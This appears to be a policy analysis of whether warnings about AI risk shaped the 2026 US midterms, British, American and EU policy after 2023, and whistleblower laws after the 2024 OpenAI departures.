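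The *Times*/Siena figure comes from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Although there is no earlier poll to compare it with, the figure limits how much Coxon could have raised the share of voters naming AI as their most important issue. If that share was under 0.5% in October, it can have risen by at most half a point since August, plus a little for sampling error. The warning could still have moved AI from tenth place to fifth on many people's lists, which a question about the single most important issue would miss.

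The exit poll's 56% is consistent with this, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor and were asked about AI and data centres directly rather than raising them unprompted. The question also combined the two, so someone angry about an electricity bill would count. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. The networks have often shared their exit polling, so this may be the same finding.

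### What candidates campaigned on

Democrats and their allies ran just two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). In the 2026 campaign, Tech Oversight found Democratic ads about AI or the technology industry in 136 races for Congress or governor. Some estimates put the cost of these ads at $60 million, or about $440,000 per race.

Many of these ads were only loosely about AI. One in Nebraska attacked Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting tax breaks for Meta, and another linked Nevada's governor to Trump's billionaire donors, such as Elon Musk. The most common theme tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Less often, candidates talked about protecting children, insurers using AI to deny health coverage, or the dangers of AI itself.

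Tech Oversight, an advocacy group opposed to the power of large technology companies, argues that the number of ads proves the message works, because campaigns test their messages before paying to air them. The number is reasonable evidence that the ads tested well, but weaker evidence that 136 campaigns each found this independently, since campaigns in the same party share consultants and polling and copy one another. If campaigns tested warnings about extinction alongside complaints about bills, their choice of ads suggests that the complaints did better.

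Data centres were also a campaign issue before Coxon resigned. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), published on 25 August, describes candidates from both parties running ads against data centres and lists the public's concerns as electricity rates, water use and jobs. Two days later, Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that the opposition had already changed the election and drawn Trump into defending the industry. Candidates were therefore attacking AI companies before September's warnings, though the warnings may have made them more willing to do so.

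### How the campaign groups fared

Groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) attributes $27.9 million of this to groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million to groups that favour stricter rules or want to curb the industry's power.

The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, the largest group favoring light regulation, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and a combined $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. It wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit arm of Public First, which wants binding rules for the most advanced models.

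The candidates' parties may explain these results, which look like a victory for the safety side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling them "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". This table sorts the candidates by party. It covers the races that Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

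| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Alliance for a Better Future (light regulation) | — | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First (stricter rules) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

All five Democrats won and ten of the 11 Republicans lost, regardless of which side of the AI debate spent money to support them. In Florida's 25th district, the two sides backed opposing candidates. Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First.

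Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to make the industry's money a political liability by campaigning against particular candidates. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, a total that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from a wave in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

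The industry's groups seem to have recognised that their cause was unpopular. Five days before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

### Whether AI decided any races

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded the morning after the 2026 midterms that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, saw a larger effect, arguing that anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories.

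Large majorities of voters opposed having a data centre in their community, and a group that large will usually vote much as the country does. CBS News's finding that most of these opponents backed Democrats therefore supports Chow less than it seems to. Most Republicans also opposed data centres but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for those voters, at least, party loyalty outweighed the issue.

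South Carolina's Senate race is the most plausible exception. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won, even though Leading the Future had spent at least $3.2 million supporting Graham. But Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas that night, so an upset in a conservative state could have happened without a local cause. Comparing Andrews's gains with those of Democrats in similar states where data centres were not an issue would be a better test.

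Ballot measures are much clearer evidence, because people vote on the issue itself rather than choosing between parties. According to Gage, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, with the only exception in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put limits on companies seeking tax breaks. These places aren't typical, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, but it is hard to explain 40 out of 41 results by that alone.

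Temporary bans on data centres could slow AI development more than warnings about extinction have, and no one had to believe those warnings to support the bans. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the bans could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States.

The election could also lead to stricter rules for AI models even if few people voted on that issue. Hashim thinks strong legislation became much more likely, partly because Democrats had called AI a priority and would need fewer Republican votes. He also expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's campaign money after seeing the candidates it backed lose. That may happen even though most of those candidates would probably have lost anyway.

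## What governments did after the 2023 warnings

No government imposed the six-month halt proposed in the pause letter, but governments did act on AI in 2023. The best evidence that a warning helped comes from Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak cited the extinction statement while his government was turning its AI policy towards safety. The evidence is weaker in the United States, where the president's aides gave other reasons for acting, and in the European Union, where legislators were already writing AI rules.

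### The halt that never came

The six-month pause the letter called for would have ended in late September 2023. During that time, Google was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4, and Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. Altman told a Senate hearing in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He had already criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, so OpenAI was probably following its own schedule rather than making a concession.

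Even politicians who welcomed the letter did not take up its main demand, a pause. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the EU's AI Act replied to it in April with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They agreed that such rapid progress needed "significant political attention" but rejected some of the letter's "more alarmist statements". They asked companies to act more responsibly and ensure they kept control of what they were building.

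### Britain's turn towards safety

Britain changed course quickly, and its government published enough at the time to show the order of events.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| End of March | A white paper leaves AI to existing regulators |
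| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 1 May | Hinton announces that he has left Google |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The extinction statement appears, and Sunak replies |
| 7 June | The government announces an AI safety summit |
| 7 September | The government renames its team the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1 and 2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

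None of the seven warnings can have led to the creation of the taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. The government first announced the taskforce in a review of defence and foreign policy, which RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March, nine days before the date on the pause letter.

The taskforce's purpose changed after the warnings. In April, the UK government said in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* that it would spend the money on infrastructure and public-service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. It also promised work on safety, partly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they distrusted. When it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair in June, it said the taskforce would research AI safety and help develop international guardrails.

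This change may have had causes other than the seven warnings. *'This is his climate change'* (Titcomb, 2023) reports that Hogarth got the job after writing a widely read *Financial Times* article about the "race to God-like AI". Ministers may have found his article more persuasive than any open letter. Titcomb also reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, became one of the groups advising the government. The center could therefore influence policy directly, whether or not its statement had changed voters' views.

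Sunak responded to the extinction statement on the day it came out. He shared it online and told broadcasters he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Eight days later, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentioned the warning just before describing the summit. Sunak quoted the statement in full in a speech on 26 October, the week before the summit, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023).

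These documents show that Sunak knew about the warning and used it to justify the summit, but they leave open whether he would have acted without it. A prime minister who had already decided to hold a summit would also have had good reason to quote hundreds of experts in support.

Some evidence suggests that Sunak had already decided to hold the summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he invited the three chief executives to it when they met on 24 May. Two sources with knowledge of the meeting also recalled him asking the executives why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety did not publish that statement until six days after the meeting. The executives may have signed early and Sunak may have heard about it, or the two sources may have merged conversations from different weeks.

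The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published on the day of the meeting, confirms that the participants discussed "existential threats" but mentions neither a declaration nor a summit. If Sunak did issue the invitation that day, the public statement could have affected how he presented the summit but not his decision to hold one. A dated planning document from May would settle the question.

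The idea of a summit dated back to at least April, when the twelve European legislators asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene one. They were replying to the pause letter, which may therefore have done more to promote a summit than to bring about a pause. It is unclear whether Sunak's advisers took the idea from them.

At Bletchley Park, governments including those of the United States and China agreed in a declaration to work together against "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). The declaration singled out biotechnology and cybersecurity as particular risks, the Centre for Future Generations notes. It did not mention extinction or commit anyone to slowing down. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023)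 reported that companies would give governments early access to their systems, though with few details.

The extinction statement has a clearer documented link to government action than Hinton's departure from Google does, even though its signatories gave up very little by signing it. The link may be clearer because the signatories included the heads of the three companies whose cooperation Sunak wanted, and his government already needed to meet them.

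### What became of the British institute

Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, at the time of the summit. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch, according to TIME. Its £100 million was around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. Before it existed, only the companies could run such tests, and they had a commercial reason to proceed whatever the results.

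The institute had little power over the companies in its early negotiations. British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. The companies refused because handing over their most valuable property to one government would invite demands from others. Officials then found they could do the tests they wanted by chatting with the models, and dropped the request. They concluded that it was more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press them and risk losing access.

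The two sides eventually agreed that the companies would not keep logs of the institute's tests on their servers, so that they could not adjust a model to pass. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the testers asked it about a harmless one that required similar skills.

These tests can reveal a danger but cannot show that a model is safe. The institute often keeps its findings and the companies' responses secret, so it is hard to tell whether the testing has made any model safer. The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but it had not put a bill before Parliament by January 2025.

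The institute has outlasted Sunak's government and is now called the AI Security Institute. When Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in 2026, the institute was the only non-American body allowed to evaluate it, according to the think tank CEPA. The institute published a warning about the model's hacking ability within a week.

In October, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The question of legal powers remained open. The same month, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

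### What moved President Biden

In the United States, the first steps came before the extinction statement, so it could not have caused them. Senior officials met Altman, Amodei and the heads of Microsoft and Google on 4 May, according to the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs*. Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the statement came out, and proposed that the government license the most powerful models. The pause letter and Hinton's departure came early enough to have had some influence, but so did the release of ChatGPT.

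In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. That autumn, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard from executives, researchers and campaigners. One forum dealt with doomsday scenarios. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but not to a general law on AI.

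Biden's executive order of 30 October went furthest. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It also directed federal agencies to write testing standards and guidance on watermarks, and covered privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers' rights.

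*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports aides' accounts of what moved Biden to act. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. He thought the government had acted too late on social media. He questioned technology executives and scientists, and told campaigners at a meeting in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

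The film does little to explain the order. Fortune (2023) notes that it premiered on 12 July, that the order was months in the making, and that Biden was alarmed before he saw it. The fake images and cloned voices are a more convincing influence because they match a specific part of the order. Boak and O'Brien report that the fakes led Biden to prioritise labelling and watermarking.

The pause letter had also asked for watermarks, but the aides' account suggests a different source for that provision in the order. The order also required companies to report large computing clusters, much as the letter had asked for tracking of computing power. The fake pictures of a dog do not explain this requirement, so concern about more powerful systems must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the executives and scientists whom Biden and his aides met.

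None of the influences the aides described was an open letter or a resignation. This is only modest evidence against a large role for the warnings, because aides speaking to reporters on the eve of a signing tend to choose anecdotes that flatter the president. It also doesn't rule out an indirect effect. Altman and Amodei both signed the extinction statement weeks after their White House meeting, and may have expressed the same fears privately at that meeting.

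Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration kept the American counterpart of Britain's institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its title. The July commitments never had legal force, so companies could interpret them as they liked.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the seven warnings. Its draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, with stricter rules for uses such as hiring or policing. *A law for foundation models* explains that this design failed for the systems behind chatbots because they have countless possible uses, many of which their developers never foresaw.

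National governments included provisions on general-purpose AI in their agreed position on the Act in December 2022, before the pause letter. The letter therefore did not introduce the subject, though it may have made legislators in the Parliament more determined to write strict rules.

The twelve legislators' reply in April 2023 somewhat supports that possibility. They promised "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" and said they had taken note of the pause letter. But they first explained that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement over the past year, had made them reconsider their work. One of the two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache, called the letter "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that the issue needed political attention, according to Fox News. His word "another" suggests the letter reinforced a conclusion he had already reached.

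Two parliamentary committees adopted duties for the developers of foundation models on 11 May, less than a month after the reply. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’* reports that the legislators justified these duties by the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems". That concern, about businesses building products on a faulty model, would have existed even if nobody had warned about extinction.

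The EU's final AI Act reflects some concern about catastrophe. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to take extra steps, including testing the models and reducing that risk. These rules have applied since August 2025, so the EU, unlike the United States, still has binding obligations that grew out of the debates of 2023. The warnings probably strengthened these obligations, but showing which clauses changed would require comparing drafts from before and after the pause letter.

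The argument over how strict the law should be continued after it passed. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. In March 2025, some of the legislators who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator, wrote to the Commission expressing "grave concern" about a draft of the code. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports their view that the draft overturned the legislators' intent.

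### ChatGPT, the warnings and the companies

ChatGPT's release is the strongest alternative explanation for most of this activity. Politicians and their voters could try the chatbot themselves, and every government action described here came after its release, except the EU's early work on the AI Act. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers "in a state of panic" in June 2023, and mentions both the extinction statement and the rise of advanced chatbots.

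Britain's documents help to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been available for four months when the government published its white paper, and for almost five when it funded the taskforce, mainly to promote growth. The government emphasised extreme risks later, after the pause letter, Hogarth's article and Hinton's departure. ChatGPT can explain why Britain wanted an AI policy, but it explains less convincingly why that policy turned to extreme risks within weeks. The shift could still have been a delayed reaction to ChatGPT or to GPT-4, which was released that March.

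Polls from that spring show no transformation in public opinion, although Titcomb writes that the extinction statement "helped to transform" it. If the statement changed British policy, it more likely did so by persuading Sunak and his advisers. One former adviser told Titcomb that Sunak had "zeroed in on it as his legacy moment", so personal ambition probably made him more receptive.

Critics argued that leading AI companies were using talk of extinction to get rules that would suit them. A lobbyist told Titcomb that this was "regulatory capture happening in real time". If governments required a licence to build powerful models, critics said, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could afford to comply but smaller competitors could not. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports similar suspicions in Washington about the technology money behind AI safety groups.

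The companies had access to policymakers. Their chief executives met Sunak and White House officials in the same month, and Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. But neither Britain nor the United States introduced a licensing system, so the companies did not get the barrier to competition that the critics predicted. Instead, they got voluntary arrangements whose terms they could negotiate, as they did over the model weights.

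That outcome fits a narrower version of the criticism, that companies welcomed regulation in general but resisted it in practice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, points out that Altman called regulation "essential" in his testimony and fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. He may have objected to that provision sincerely, but his early support was a poor predictor of what his company would accept.

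The AI Now Institute also argues that existential fears drew policymakers' attention away from harms that companies were already causing. Biden's order is a counterexample, since labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House over such harms and the order addressed many of them. The argument fits Britain better. Titcomb expected the Bletchley summit to focus almost entirely on existential risks, and reported that the government had disbanded an advisory board set up five years earlier to deal with problems such as biased AI.

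## What changed after the 2024 OpenAI departures

OpenAI stopped using its exit contracts to keep former staff quiet, which was the clearest result of the 2024 departures. Members of Congress then took up the employees' complaints about secrecy, but Congress had apparently passed no law in response by early December 2026. California passed one in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill that some of the same employees had supported.

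### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff largely in shares. Because the company was private, staff could usually sell those shares only when OpenAI arranged a sale, called a tender offer. It could therefore pressure a departing employee by threatening to cancel the shares or to exclude the employee from future sales.

On 22 May 2024, Vox published an article, reposted by North County Cruisers, based on documents it had obtained about OpenAI. It quotes a letter that gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested shares. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, and OpenAI then told him that he would be excluded from tender offers instead. Kokotajlo, who also refused, had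 about $2 million at stake, according to TIME.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | OpenAI starts using the clause that threatens vested shares |
| 10 April 2023 | Altman signs incorporation documents that let the company cancel shares |
| April 2024 | Kokotajlo leaves |
| 17 May 2024 | Vox reports the terms |
| 18 May 2024 | Altman apologises and promises not to cancel vested shares |
| 22 May 2024 | Vox publishes the documents, and OpenAI says it is releasing most former staff from the ban on criticism |
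| 23 May 2024 | CNBC reports the memo to former staff |

OpenAI made further concessions as Vox revealed more. Altman's apology was about the shares. OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism four days later, when Vox had the documents and was asking about them. Altman said OpenAI had already spent a month fixing the paperwork, but that would not explain why it waited until that week to lift the ban. The link between the publicity and the change in the contracts is therefore well documented.

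Altman also said he had not known about the threat to vested shares, although he had signed the incorporation documents that allowed it. His signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, but it does not prove that he was lying, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

The new terms still had gaps. OpenAI's statement, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, kept the ban on criticism where it was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. One former employee was free to criticise the company but still could not acknowledge the earlier ban without permission from the human resources department. On tender offers, OpenAI told Vox only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change.

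Former staff have since criticised OpenAI more formally. According to Fortune (2025), twelve of them accused the company of betraying its mission and asked a federal judge in April 2025 to let them give their views on Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. Under the old terms, anyone who had signed an exit agreement would have risked breaking it by joining them.

### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

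On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked every leading AI company for the freedom that OpenAI had just conceded. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but neither Leike nor Sutskever is among the named signatories.

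The letter argued that AI companies know about dangers of their systems that nobody else does, and have a financial interest in avoiding oversight. Employees could disclose those dangers, but ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers were not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates this with the break-in at Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen it and told a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have prevented the company from firing them.

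The signatories asked companies to do four things:

- stop banning criticism about risks, or punishing it by interfering with vested shares
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

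The letter mentions human extinction as a possible outcome but does not ask anyone to slow down, or governments to restrict what companies build.

Whistleblowers also took the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. In a letter dated 1 July, they asked its chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce those rules against OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the whistleblowers also gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which shared it with the Associated Press. The whistleblowers were anonymous, so it is unknown whether any of them had resigned over safety. It is also unclear whether the SEC ever took action.

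### What senators asked and what OpenAI answered

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July, citing news reports as their reason (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, 2024). The reports, listed in a footnote, include Vox's on why Leike and Sutskever had left, as well as coverage of the Right to Warn letter, the SEC complaint, a hack of OpenAI and rushed safety tests. The departures were therefore one documented reason for the senators' letter, but not the only one.

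Most of the senators' 12 questions were about safety rather than contracts. They asked whether OpenAI would keep the promise it made in 2023, when it set up Leike and Sutskever's team, to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. They also asked whether it would give the government its next major model to test before release.

OpenAI replied on 31 July that it would keep the 20% promise and would not enforce the bans on criticism, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). But it now said the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. The senators had also asked about tender offers, and OpenAI answered by repeating that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares.

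After the senators asked OpenAI about testing, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed in late August to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. The senators' letter may have led OpenAI to agree sooner, but Altman had described talks with the institute as already under way, and the senators had not written to Anthropic.

Grassley wrote separately on 1 August, citing the Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint and asking for copies of OpenAI's revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He noted that he had objected to restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, and cited his work from 2014 and 2017. The OpenAI employees had given him a new example of a problem he already cared about. According to Press Herald (2024), OpenAI responded that it had voided the bans for all current and former employees in May. The response did not mention the exception for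 mutual agreements that OpenAI had made at the time.

### The September 2024 hearing

On 17 September 2024, a Senate subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at or helped to oversee AI companies. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) reproduces their testimony. Only William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI that year. Helen Toner had left its board after Altman's firing and return in November 2023, and the other two witnesses had worked at Google and Meta.

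Saunders told the senators that he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let hundreds of employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory testing by outsiders before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight body. Toner also asked for whistleblower protection, as one of six measures that she said would not hold back innovation.

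Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, observed that company executives always seemed to have a financial interest in what they said, while these witnesses had less reason to paint a rosy picture. Politicians routinely flatter their witnesses, but his remark is some evidence that a warning is more credible to a legislator when the speaker has no financial interest in it. The experiments on public opinion have not isolated this effect.

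The hearing did not produce the strict rules that its leaders favoured. Hawley and the chair, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed a framework that would require companies to get a licence for high-risk AI development. They published it in September 2023, so the 2024 departures did not lead to it. Saunders endorsed its proposals for oversight and transparency.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

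Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. Its text lists six sponsors, including Grassley and Schatz, who had written to OpenAI the previous summer, and Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, who had attended the hearing.

The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. That would close the gap the Right to Warn letter identified. Staff could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and anyone punished for reporting could get their job back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The bill would do less for someone who goes straight to the press or the public, as Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

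*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Sen. Chris Coons's office, gives AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason for the bill, and Grassley's 2024 letter shows that he had encountered such agreements at OpenAI. Given his long interest in whistleblower protection, he might have proposed something similar eventually. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that the American financial industry got its whistleblower laws after the collapse of Enron and the 2008 crisis. No comparable AI disaster had happened by May 2025, so the OpenAI employees are the best explanation for why senators wrote a bill specifically for AI workers when they did.

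Twenty-two groups wrote to the chair of the committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. But as of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it to that committee. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors. Its progress then depended on disputes unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The bill's contents were still in dispute on 12 November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). It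 is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment will survive.

A third attempt is part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would turn leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones. In exchange, it would restrict states' own AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two representatives later introduced the part on independent audits and transparency reports as a bill, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports.

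### California's SB 1047

State legislators moved faster than Congress. In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the AI models that were most expensive to train. Kokotajlo, Leike and Sutskever had not yet left OpenAI, so their departures did not prompt the bill, though they later gave it some of its best-informed supporters.

SB 1047 came closer to limiting AI development than any of the federal whistleblower proposals. It would have required companies to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down completely before training one that cost more than $100 million and used a very large amount of computing power. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue violators, and it included protections for whistleblowers.

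OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied in a public letter that they had left because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and that its opposition did not surprise them. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

California's legislature had already passed SB 1047 in late August, so the September letter could only have influenced Governor Newsom. He vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it targeted only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The industry had lobbied hard against the bill, and several members of Congress from California had opposed it too, so the veto is weak evidence about how persuasive the former employees were.

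### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on rules for advanced AI, and in 2025 Wiener tried again with SB 53. Its first full version, in February, contained little besides whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, both taken from SB 1047. Wiener added transparency rules that summer, after the experts published their report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

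New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, at about the same time. The table compares the three measures.

| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Do not release models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | No | Dropped from the final law |
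| Pay for yearly outside audits | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |

Under SB 53, companies may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These rules resemble parts of the first two requests in the Right to Warn letter.

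SB 53's protection is narrower than the letter asked for. It covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks, so an engineer who noticed a danger by chance might not qualify. It protects reports to the authorities or within the company, but not statements to the press. Sayidali and colleagues also criticise the law for counting a danger only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law might not have protected Kokotajlo's freedom to criticise OpenAI in public, which he risked his shares to keep.

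The departures are a plausible cause of SB 53's whistleblower rules. Wiener made such rules the centre of his new bill nine months after Vox published the exit agreements. The governor's experts also noted that a company can endanger the public without breaking a law, which was the Right to Warn letter's main argument. But any employment lawyer could see this gap in whistleblower law, and it is unclear whether Wiener or the experts took the idea from the former employees. Comparing versions of SB 1047 from before and after May 2024 could help settle this. If the clause on contracts appeared or grew stronger only after Vox's report, the evidence for a link would be much firmer.

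The evidence that the departures led to SB 53's transparency rules is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, and the White House had obtained voluntary promises about testing from AI companies in July of that year. California made some companies' existing practices a legal requirement, which legislators could have done without the departures.

### New York's RAISE Act

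The RAISE Act is poor evidence that the departures had any effect. Its early drafts protected employees who reported dangers, but the final law has no such section. Most states protect only people who report violations of the law, but Sayidali and colleagues note that New York is an exception, so it had less need of such a section.

Unlike California's SB 53, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban. The claim that the OpenAI departures shaped the act is unsupported unless its drafting records mention them.

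### Staff protection and limits on development

The departures appear to have done more to protect staff than to limit what companies can build. OpenAI changed its contracts and California protected some whistleblowers, while bans on releasing dangerous models failed in both states. But for several reasons, this doesn't show that warnings from departing employees can win only narrow rules.

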